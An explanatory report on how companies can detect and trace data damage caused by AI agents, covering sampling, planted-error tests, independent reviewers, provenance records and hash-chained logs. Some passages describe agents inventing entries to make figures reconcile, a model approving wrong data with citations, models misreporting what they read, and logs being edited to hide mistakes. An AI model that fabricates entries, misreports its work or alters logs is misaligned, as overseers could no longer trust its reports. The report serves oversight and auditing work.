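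A fixed ledger program can check the balance sheet because

closing balances = opening balances + entries

The program adds the model's own entries to the opening balances and compares the result with the balance sheet the model reported. The two often differed. DeepSeek Chat reported a fully correct balance sheet in only 6.7% of cases, but adding up its entries gave a correct one in 47.3%. GPT-5, the best of the six models, reported a correct balance sheet in 46.5%.

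The researchers then gave three models one chance to revise their answers. For each section of the balance sheet, the program listed the difference between the total the model had reported and the total its entries implied, for instance $48,500 versus $51,300 for current assets. It did not reveal the correct answer. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same feedback made the models worse at noticing contradictory documents. The share they identified correctly fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test had only 23 contradictory cases, so these drops amount to about 3, 4 and 12 cases. The smallest drop could be due to chance, but the largest is hard to explain that way.

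Tumpati and colleagues suggest that a list of differences pushes a model to reconcile the figures when it should report that the documents conflict. The same pressure leads agents to invent entries. A company could reduce this pressure by checking the documents for contradictions in a separate step, before giving the model any feedback about balances, though the study did not test this.

The ledger program does not check citations, so a balance sheet may follow from its entries even when those entries cite the wrong documents. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it had the right account and amount. The models are also no longer the newest, and current ones may need the feedback less.

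### Testing the detector with known damage

A detector may report no problems because the data is clean or because the detector is broken. It might skip a table, compare a file with itself or, like some of the checks in Wu's assistant, test nothing. Running it on a deliberately damaged copy of the data shows whether it reports the damage.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) injected known damage into each of nine database systems and required their state diff to find it before they ran their experiment.

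Other measures in the same study were incomplete. One counted the destructive commands that agents sent, but it missed some kinds of updates in databases that don't use tables. By that count, attempted damage varied 4.1 times as much between databases as between models. When the researchers included most of the missing updates, the ratio fell to between 2.5 and 2.9. They also marked every 50th record as protected and measured damage by the loss of those records, but this missed runs in which agents deleted only unmarked records.

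The shop could test its checks on a copy of its database. It might merge 20 pairs of customers known to be different people, swap the amounts within 20 pairs of orders, and delete one row while adding another. A check that finds none of the wrong merges is no use for catching that mistake, even if it is good at finding missing values.

The injected errors should resemble the mistakes agents make. Abedjan and colleagues found that most tools did much better on artificial errors than on real ones. One method for finding unusual values caught 73% of the errors in an artificially damaged address list, but only 7% in a university's real supplier records. A detector that finds most injected errors may therefore find a much smaller share of real ones.

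The number of injected errors matters too. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) compares detectors on tables with errors in 10% to 30% of the cells, but the animal data had errors in only 0.1%. If a share *e* of values is wrong, and a detector flags a share *r* of the wrong values and a share *f* of the correct ones, then

precision = *re* / (*re* + *f*(1 − *e*))

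Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct values. If 20% of cells contain errors, about 96% of its warnings are right. If only 0.1% of cells contain errors, about 8% of its warnings are right, and a reviewer has to check about 12 warnings to find each real error.

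## Finding damage by sampling, repeating the work and planting errors

Some wrong values break no rule. Two accounts named Maria Garcia with different addresses may belong to two people or to one person who has moved. Someone may have to read old emails or call a customer to find out. If that takes ten minutes per merge, checking all 400 of the shop's merges would take about 67 hours. The shop could check a sample instead, but it needs to know how much it can learn from one.

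### How many records to check

Let *p* be the share of records that are wrong. A sample of *n* random records from a large set contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the shop, 12 of the 400 merges are wrong, so *p* is 3%, and the formula gives a sample of 50 a 78% chance of including a wrong merge. The true chance is a little higher. A reviewer doesn't check the same merge twice, so each correct merge they set aside raises the share of wrong ones among the rest. For a set of *N* records with *K* errors, the exact chance is

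1 − (*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

For a sample of 50 of the shop's merges, the product of the fractions from 388/400 to 339/351 is 0.20, so the chance of finding at least one wrong merge is 80%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 88 merges.

Finding one error is much easier than finding them all. A sample of 50 contains 1.5 wrong merges on average, but to be 95% sure of finding all 12, the reviewer would have to check 399 of the 400. The reviewer can therefore use a sample to learn that something went wrong and what to search for.

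Knowing which records the agent touched also reduces the number the reviewer has to check. Without a list of the merges, the reviewer would have to sample from all 9,600 remaining accounts and check about 2,100 of them to have the same 95% chance.

If a sample contains no errors, the "rule of three" gives a limit on how many there could be. It comes from finding the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

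(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A reviewer who checks 300 accounts and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%. In a table of 9,600 accounts, up to 96 could still be wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this calculation for samples of more than 30, but also advises asking how thorough the search was. If the reviewer notices only 80% of the errors they look at, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

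Checking suspicious records first usually finds more errors than random checking for the same amount of work. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact on data entry reliability* (2008) compared the two approaches on questionnaire data. Random checks found 1 wrong age in 800, while checks guided by a computer filter found 11 in 416. But the filter leaves out records that look normal, so estimating the overall error rate also requires some random checks.

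### Errors that come in clusters

When an agent's errors cluster, a sample can be much less informative than its size suggests. An agent that misreads an instruction may get every record wrong in one run and none in the next. In Microsoft's editing tests, a few large failures caused most of the loss.

Suppose the shop's agent made the 400 merges in 50 runs of eight, and all 12 errors came from two of the runs, six in each. If a reviewer picks six runs at random and checks every merge in them, the reviewer has only a 23% chance of finding an error in those 48 checks. If the reviewer instead checks one random merge from each of the 50 runs, the chance is 94%.

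Statisticians describe clustering by a correlation *r* between records in the same run. It is 0 if an error in one record gives no information about the others, and 1 if the records in a run are always all right or all wrong. When a sample has *m* records from each run, its effective size is its actual size divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

In the example, *r* is about 0.7. Checking whole runs of eight gives a divisor of 5.9, so the 48 merges are worth about eight independent ones. Checking one merge per run gives a divisor of 1. The formula describes how precisely a sample measures the error rate and is only a rough guide to the chance of finding an error. Eight independent merges would have a 22% chance of including an error, close to the 23% for whole runs. But 50 independent merges would have only about a 78% chance, compared with 94% for one merge from every run, which is certain to sample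 both bad runs.

Auditors should take a few records from each of many runs. If the agent's instructions or model changed partway through the job, they should also sample records from before and after the change. When they find an error, the rest of that run is the best place to look next.

### Reviewers miss errors and raise false alarms

Even careful reviewers miss many errors. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found an average of 57% of the defects. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields.

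False alarms are a problem for reviewers as well as for automatic detectors. Suppose 0.5% of 10,000 records are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the correct ones. On average, the reviewer will flag 40 wrong records and about 498 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong records | 40 | 10 |
| 9,950 correct records | about 498 | about 9,452 |

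Only about 7% of the flags are real errors. The review is still useful, because a slower second check of the 538 flagged records would find 40 of the 50 errors. But it would be a mistake to treat the share of flagged records, 5.4%, as the error rate. If *q* is the share of records flagged, *d* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct records flagged, then

error rate = (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

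This gives the right answer of 0.5%, but a small error in *f* would change the result a lot. If the reviewer's false alarm rate were 5.3% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply an error rate of only 0.1%. To measure *d* and *f*, the shop would need to give the reviewer records whose correct values it already knows.

### How well language models find errors

Language models are a natural choice for reviewing thousands of records. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), He, Gu and colleagues tested them on FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 errors. GPT-4o inserted the errors, and five experts checked them. Some are obvious, such as a date of April 31. Finding others requires comparing distant parts of a document, such as a growth rate in the text and the numbers in a table.

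| Kind of error | Errors GPT-4o caught | GPT-4o's flags that were right | Errors people caught | People's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.8% | 39.2% | 60.6% | 83.3% |
| Financial knowledge | 52.4% | 43.2% | 44.7% | 85.0% |
| Financial reasoning | 57.4% | 28.4% | 44.0% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o caught more errors than people did, but most of its flags were wrong. The scoring somewhat understates its performance, because a flag on the right sentence counted as wrong if the model misnamed the type of error. But GPT-4o may have had an advantage in finding errors it had written itself. Long documents were much harder. The best model's F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, was about 60% on industry research reports but under 10% on bond prospectuses.

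He and colleagues ran these models in May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on an older benchmark, AuditBench. Each model received a financial statement and a list of invented transactions to compare it with. Both models accepted every correct statement and flagged every statement with a single error. GPT-4 located the wrong entry in 74% of cases, but it completed the whole audit, including citing the relevant accounting rule and correcting the statement, in only 4%.

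Newer models did worse at recognizing correct financial statements when they had no transactions to check against. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested 14 models on shortened statements from 43 large US companies. Nine flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as wrong, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which flagged all of them.

The models' arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory and got $18.2 billion, then reported an error because the statement listed total current assets as $35.0 billion. The difference was other assets that the shortened statement left out. Panda's instructions to check a list of such sums may have encouraged this mistake. Even so, a company using one of these models with similar instructions would learn nothing from its warnings.

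Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms in 43 statements, though by the rule of three its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Some of the errors were easy to spot because Panda's program had changed round numbers into ones with decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model found 79% of the errors.

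In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak tested more recent systems by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. The study did not measure false alarms, so the best system could also have flagged hundreds of correct sentences.

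Models can also approve wrong data and cite evidence for it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers asked a model to check a table of facts about ten research papers against the papers. They had swapped some of the table's rows and columns, which made 40 cells wrong. The model approved all 40 and gave page numbers for them. It also approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. A shifted list of customer addresses would contain the same kind of error.

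Asking a model for an overall grade is even less sensitive to errors than asking it to find them. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors, one at a time, in copies of a data analysis. Only invented data much lowered the grades that models gave. The other errors included a wrong main finding and a test script that tested nothing. The models may have detected some of these errors and given them little weight, but someone who saw only the grades would not have known about them.

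### Doing the work twice

Another way to find errors is to repeat the job independently and compare the results. Clinical researchers have long done this when copying paper forms into a database. In double data entry, two people type in the same form separately, and a third resolves any differences.

Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% of values for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. Few of the studies compared the two methods directly, so the difference may partly reflect more careful teams choosing double entry. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four drug trials, also describes double entry as far better than reading the data aloud or checking it by eye. But in those trials, correcting the typing errors made little difference to the conclusions about the drug.

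If the two typists made errors independently, both would get the same value wrong only about 8 times in a million. The measured error rate for double entry is more than 100 times higher. The studies count errors in different ways, but many of the remaining errors probably come from something that affects both typists, such as unclear handwriting or a mistake on the form. Double entry cannot catch a mistake on the form because both typists copy it correctly. Garza and colleagues measured a much higher error rate, 6.57%, for the earlier step of finding the right facts in a patient's medical record.

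When a program produced the data, repeating the work can take little effort. The shop could rerun its credit limit program on the raw orders and compare the results with the stored limits. It should use the same version of the program and of every library it depends on, the same settings and, if the program uses random numbers, the same starting seed. Engineers often save all of this in a container, a package that recreates the same software environment on another machine. Any difference in the results then means that the orders, the limits or the program have changed since the first run.

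Matching results show only that the stored values follow from the data and the program. If the shop reran the program on the merged orders, it would get the same wrong limit for Maria Garcia, so it has to start from data saved before the agent's work. Similarly, rerunning a gene analysis would convert SEPT2 to a date again if the conversion were one of the steps.

A language model may act differently each time it does a task, so repeating a request to an agent is a different test from rerunning a saved program. If the agent wrote a script to make the changes, its operator should keep the script and rerun that. If the agent decided each case itself, repeated runs can show which decisions were uncertain. For example, a merge of two records that the agent makes in only two of five runs is worth checking by hand, though one it makes in all five may still be wrong.

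### When a second agent makes the same mistake

The shop could ask a second agent to find duplicates in the saved customer table. The shop would then examine every pair on which the two agents disagree. This works well for careless slips. But if both agents assume that records with the same name belong to the same customer, they will agree about all 12 wrong merges.

Different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so using two of the strongest models does not avoid the problem.

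Programs written by different models also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program, but used coding agents instead of people. An initial test was passed by 48 of the agents' programs. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

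Combining the programs still helped a lot. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 smaller problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that a majority vote among three or five programs gave a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all the programs.

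Separate checks can also share reference data, which is harder to notice than a shared model. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite database with two supposedly independent checks that used the same table of status codes. Errors in that table affected both checks equally, so they could never disagree about a code. The errors were found only by going back to the definitions in the original catalog.

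A second agent is therefore more useful if it works from different evidence. The shop's first agent matched customers by name. A second agent that matched them by payment card and delivery address would probably make different mistakes.

### Planting errors to estimate how many remain

Besides testing a detector, planted errors can help a company estimate how many real errors a reviewer has missed. If the reviewer finds the same share of real errors as of planted ones, then

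total real errors ≈ real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

Suppose the shop adds 20 wrong merges to a copy of its merge list, and a reviewer finds 16 of them along with 9 real errors. The shop would estimate that the list has 9 × 20/16, or about 11, real errors in total, so about two remain. The list actually has 12, so three remain.

The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, as artificial errors were for most of the tools that Abedjan and colleagues tested. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on answers that a model got by querying a database. Checks by a model stopped 70% to 90% of the planted errors, but the full set of checks stopped only 43.7% of the real errors. If the shop's reviewer found 80% of the planted errors but 40% of the real ones, the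 shop would estimate half the true number.

The person or model doing the review should not know how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) measured the effect of stating the number in the prompt. GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20.

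A reviewer may also report real errors that nobody planted, so its other findings shouldn't all be counted as false alarms. In a real audit, the company wants to find these existing errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 planted errors, in which a reviewer lost points for correctly finding an error that was already in the material.

### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

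Two reviewers who check the same records separately can provide a similar estimate without planted errors. For example, one might find 30 errors and the other 24, with 18 on both lists.

The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, which must be about 40. Together the two found 36 different errors, so about four remain. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors with *c* in common, then

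total ≈ *ab*/*c*

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this estimate to the mathematician George Pólya. Biologists use the same method to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Small numbers make the estimate unstable. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977) gives an example with 100 errors, in which one reviewer finds 20 and another finds 25. If they have five in common, the estimate is exactly 100. With four in common it is 125, and with six it is 83. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and recommend a version that corrects for bias in small samples:

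total ≈ (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1

For the reviewers who found 30 and 24 errors, this formula also gives about 40. Unlike the simpler formula, it still gives an answer when the reviewers found no errors in common.

Both versions assume that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the reviewers will mostly find the same easy ones, and the estimate will be too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, reports that such estimates tend to be too low. The estimate can be too high if the reviewers look for different things, such as addresses and amounts, because they will then find few of the same errors.

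Using two copies of one model as the reviewers could be badly misleading. If there are 40 errors and both copies find the same 30, the formula gives a total of 30, which implies that none remain when ten do. Two different models would be better, but omissions like the seven that every system missed in Litvak's test would still not affect an estimate based on the overlap between the models' findings.

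It may be better to make one of the reviewers a person. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine lists of relevant papers that people and language models had picked from the same set. Of the 316 papers that researchers confirmed as relevant, seven were on only one list, and each time a person or a team of people had made that list. The comparison slightly favors people, because nobody could confirm a paper that the main searches had all missed.

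## What logs and provenance records must contain

Once a reviewer finds a wrong merge, someone has to work out how it happened. Suppose order 88 in the shop's database has customer number 1042, but the other Maria Garcia placed it. To explain and repair that one value, an investigator needs to know

- the old value (7315) and the new one (1042),
- the time of the change,
- which agent made it, and with which version of which model,
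- the instruction the agent was following,
- the tool call that made the change,
- the data the agent had read beforehand.

The old value lets the shop restore the order, and the time of the change shows which nightly jobs used the wrong value. If a single model version made all 12 wrong merges, the shop should check that version's other work too. The instruction helps establish whether the agent had permission to make the change, and the tool call helps distinguish a bad decision by the agent from a fault in the tool. The data the agent had read can explain its decision. If the agent saw two different addresses and merged the customers anyway, it was following a bad rule. If its search returned only names, it could not have told the two people apart, and the shop should change the search.

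### What ordinary records leave out

Many companies already have some of these facts, spread over several kinds of record. A change log lists each row that a database changes. A history table keeps every past version of a row, with the dates between which it was current. Git keeps only the versions of files that somebody has saved, or "committed". An agent transcript contains the text that the model received and produced, including its tool calls and their results. The exact contents depend on the product and its settings, but they usually look like this:

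| | Change log | History table | Git | Agent transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | Usually | Yes | Yes, if committed | Only if the agent read it |
| New value | Yes | Yes | Yes, once committed | Often, in the tool call |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Time of the commit | Sometimes |
| Agent | At most a database account | Only with an added column | Name in the committer's settings | Usually |
| Model version | No | No | Only if someone adds it | Sometimes |
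| Instruction | No | No | Only if someone adds it | Yes |
| Tool call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Data read | No | No | No | Yes, unless the harness cut it |

The agent's transcript alone is often not enough to repair the data. To move customer 7315's orders, the agent may send one command that changes every matching row and get back only "5 rows changed", so the transcript contains none of the order numbers. The shop therefore also needs the database's records and a way to connect them to the transcript. It could give each tool call a unique number and store that number with every row the call changes. Otherwise the investigator has to match the records by time, which is unreliable when several agents write through the same database account.

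*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry for a single tool call. It contains an event number, the time to the millisecond, the session, the user, the dated model version, the agent's own version, and the plan and permission under which the agent acted. When one agent hands work to another, the entry should also name every person and agent in the chain. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that permission systems typically keep only the most recent caller. If the shop's manager asks a planning agent for the merges and it passes them to a second agent, a log that names only the second agent won't show that the request came from the manager.

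Some databases let an investigator fill in missing details later. *Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment* (2017) describes a method that reruns an old command on the tables as they stood at the time and traces which rows contributed to each changed row. The method needs only a log of past commands and access to past versions of the tables. *Reenactment for Read-Committed Snapshot Isolation* (2016) names Oracle, DB2 and Microsoft's SQL Server among the databases that support both. On one commercial database, turning these features on added about 20% overhead for write-only workloads and about 5% for mixed ones. The method can't recover why an agent sent a command.

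### Recording what the model saw

The harness shortens long sessions and can drop a user's rules, so the instruction the model had when it acted may differ from the one the user typed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which the shortening methods kept an average of 17% of users' constraints. If a log holds only the original request, an investigator may blame the agent for ignoring a rule that was no longer in its context.

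Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever content moves: when a tool's result enters the model's working text, when the harness shortens that text, when the agent saves something to long-term memory, and when the agent acts. Each record contains the time, the person or program responsible, any approval in force, the checks that ran, and hashes of the content before and after. A hash, like a checksum, identifies the content without copying it.

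The harness writes these records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness also labels each piece of text with its source, based on which tool call returned it, because a label taken from the text itself would be easy to fake. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a check of this kind in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

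*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, goes further in recording what the model saw. For every call to the model, it lists the stored items that the harness considered, whether the harness included each one, and the reason for any omission, such as a missing permission or a lack of space. The shop could learn from such a list that the agent never saw the second Maria Garcia's address because it did not fit.

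Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 runs, 120 of which contained a fault they had planted. Using the full records, a program identified the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. It did so in 16.7% using only a log of tool calls, and in 10.8% using a common software-tracing format. Removing the links between pieces of content from the full records lowered the rate to 48.3%. The comparison favors the new records because the researchers planted the kinds of fault they had designed the records to catch. It shows that a log of tool calls is usually not enough to locate these faults, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

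### Why-, where- and how-provenance

Database researchers have studied for decades how to trace a result to the data behind it. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares three kinds of provenance for a query's results. Why-provenance lists the sets of input rows, where each set is enough to produce a given result row. Where-provenance identifies the cell a value came from. How-provenance describes how the input rows combined to produce the result.

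Suppose the shop emails a coupon to every customer who has bought a garden chair. Its query joins the customers and orders tables. Let *c* be the row for customer 1042, and let *o*₁ and *o*₂ be two chair orders with her customer number. She placed *o*₁, but the other Maria Garcia placed *o*₂. The query puts customer 1042 on the coupon list.

The why-provenance of her row on the list is {{*c*, *o*₁}, {*c*, *o*₂}}, because her customer row and either order would be enough. If the query copies her name from the customers table, the where-provenance of the name is the name cell in row *c*. The how-provenance is

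*c*·*o*₁ + *c*·*o*₂

This notation comes from Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*. Multiplication means that the query used rows together, and addition means that it had alternatives. A row that is absent counts as 0. To see what happens without the wrong order, the shop sets *o*₂ to 0:

*c*·*o*₁ + *c*·0 = *c*·*o*₁

The result isn't 0, so customer 1042 stays on the list and keeps her coupon. If *o*₁ were also wrong, the result would be 0 and she would drop off the list. She would also drop off if *c* were wrong, since both terms contain *c*.

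A plain list of the contributing rows would be *c*, *o*₁ and *o*₂, which doesn't show whether she needs both orders to qualify. Green and colleagues give an example in which two results have the same contributing rows, *r* and *s*, but the first has provenance 2*r*² + *rs* and the second 2*s*² + *rs*. If *s* is wrong, the first becomes 2*r*² and still holds, while the second becomes 0 and no longer does. The exponents and coefficients also carry information that why-provenance lacks. The term 2*r*² means the query can produce the result in two ways, each using row *r* twice.

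A row can survive while a number in it changes. If *o*₁ was for $40 and *o*₂ for $25, the database gives customer 1042 a total of $65. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, handle totals by attaching provenance to each amount:

(*c*·*o*₁)⊗40 + (*c*·*o*₂)⊗25

The symbol ⊗ pairs an amount with the rows it depends on. Setting *o*₂ to 0 leaves $40, so the shop should keep her row but recalculate anything based on the total, including her credit limit. The alternative is to store a separate total for every combination of rows that might be wrong, and the number of combinations doubles with each added order.

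Removing *o*₂ from 1042's total does not return the order to 7315. To do that, the provenance must include the merge itself. Bourhis, Deutch and Moskovitch (2020), in *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries*, give each transaction its own symbol. If *m* stands for the merge, the order has provenance *o*₂·*m* under customer 1042, meaning it exists there only if the merge happened, and *o*₂ − *m* under customer 7315, meaning it exists there only if the merge did not happen. Setting *m* to 0 removes the order from 1042 and restores it to 7315. The method covers only changes that select rows by comparing columns with fixed values, such as "every order with customer number 7315".

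Where-provenance helps most directly with a single wrong value. *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) describes tracing an incorrect phone number in a query's result to the cell it came from. But *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) notes that versions of where-provenance for database updates link data only to exact copies. They would not link a credit limit to any order, because the limit is calculated rather than copied.

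All of these methods require knowing exactly what each operation does with its inputs. If an agent reads 40 rows and then writes a value of its own choosing, the methods cannot show which rows affected that value.

### Entities, activities and agents

A looser kind of provenance can include steps whose inner workings nobody knows. *PROV-DM*, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data or another object. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers the shop's manager as well as the AI agent.

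In the shop, the customer table before the merge and the table after it are two entities, because one has rows that the other lacks. The merge is an activity that used the first table and generated the second. One link connects the AI agent to the merge, and another records that the agent acted on behalf of the manager. An investigator can follow these links from the damaged table back to the manager's request.

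The standard also distinguishes using data from deriving something from it. A log can prove that an agent read an address before it merged two customer records, but not that the address affected its decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes influence from support. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it.

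*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It adds record types for the agent, each tool use, each model call, the prompt and the response. It also records the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. These records join the same graph as the ordinary data and programs, so investigators can trace a sensor reading through a prompt to a decision and on to whatever used that decision.

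Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several control settings, a program scores them, and an agent picks one. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so an early mistake can affect thousands of later layers. They show five searches that the provenance graph makes possible, such as finding the prompt behind a surprising decision, or tracing bad data to its origin and to everything it reached.

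This demonstration used a workflow that imitated the printer's because the live sensor link was still in development. Souza and colleagues did not measure how often the searches found the true cause of an error. Their software stored only an identifier and a name for the agent itself, though the design also allows software versions to be recorded. Better evidence may take time, since Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests a complete chain of provenance.

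### Checking the calculation behind an answer

An agent can also read the right data and calculate the wrong value from it, so a log should keep the calculation as well as the answer. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* sets out seven requirements for this record. The record should state the calculation explicitly, in a form that a computer can run, using tables and columns that exist. The operations should match the request, a rerun on the same data should give the same result, and the final answer should follow from that result. A reviewer should be able to inspect the whole record.

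The study proposes that an agent fill in an "execution contract" before it runs a query. Suppose an analyst asks which region had the highest revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The contract lists the tables, the column that links them, the filters, the grouping and the formula. A program can then check that the query leaves out trial accounts and divides by the number of customers.

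One experiment measured how often correct answers came from faulty calculations. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given 100 database questions with three prompts. One prompt asked only for a query, another asked for a short summary of the planned steps first, and the last asked for a contract first. A program compared each query with a reference query and failed it for problems such as a missing filter, a wrong join or a wrong grouping.

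| Prompt | Correct answers | Queries that passed | Correct answers whose query failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 39 | 11 (55.0%) |
| Summary first | 22 | 43 | 13 (59.1%) |
| Contract first | 24 | 40 | 11 (45.8%) |

About half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the check. A faulty query can return the right answer by luck. If trial accounts bring in little revenue, for example, a query that doesn't exclude them may still return the right region until the data changes.

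The true share of lucky answers is probably lower, because the program could mark a correct query wrong if it was written differently from the reference. The study also can't show that contracts help, because with only 24 correct answers, the uncertainty range for the contract prompt is 25.6% to 67.2%.

The counts also suggest that the check was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Across the three prompts, the queries passed for 47% of the correct answers and 39% of the wrong ones. Some of the wrong answers may reflect ambiguous questions, a possibility noted in the study. The model also answered far fewer questions correctly than systems built for this benchmark. The results are good evidence that checking an answer is different from checking its calculation, but they give only a weak indication of how often agents reach correct answers through faulty calculations.

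### Showing that nobody has changed the log

A log is poor evidence if the agent, or a person who wants to hide a mistake, could have edited it. The log should be somewhere the agent cannot write, and a hash chain can reveal later changes. Each record *r* gets a hash that depends on the record and on the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

The function *H* gives a completely different number if its input changes slightly, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same number. If someone edits the fifth record, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash means the sixth record's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the owner should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, whose copy would not match a rewritten log.

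A Merkle tree makes it quicker to check a single record. It combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

root = *H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*))

To prove that the third record belongs to the log, the shop needs to give an auditor only the record itself and the hashes *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*). The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the one the shop sent out earlier. In a log of a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, and the auditor doesn't have to see any other customer's records.

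Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder applies both methods to records of agents' actions. It adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and it detected edited, deleted and reordered records in tests on synthetic data. Wang and colleagues found few agent systems with any reported protection of this kind in their review.

Like a checksum, these methods can prove that nobody has changed a record since the owner sent out its hash, but not that the record was correct when the harness wrote it. If the shop's log contains the false entry "merged duplicate customers 1042 and 7315", that entry will still pass a hash-chain check. A hash chain also can't reveal a change that an agent made through a route without logging. *Agent libOS* similarly warns that a complete set of its own records does not mean that an action was safe or that the model reasoned correctly.

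### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or judging people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most uses the article does not list specific fields, such as the old and new values of changed data. Other articles require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

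These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The shop's merging agent probably would not count as high-risk, but an AI system that decided which customers deserved credit could.

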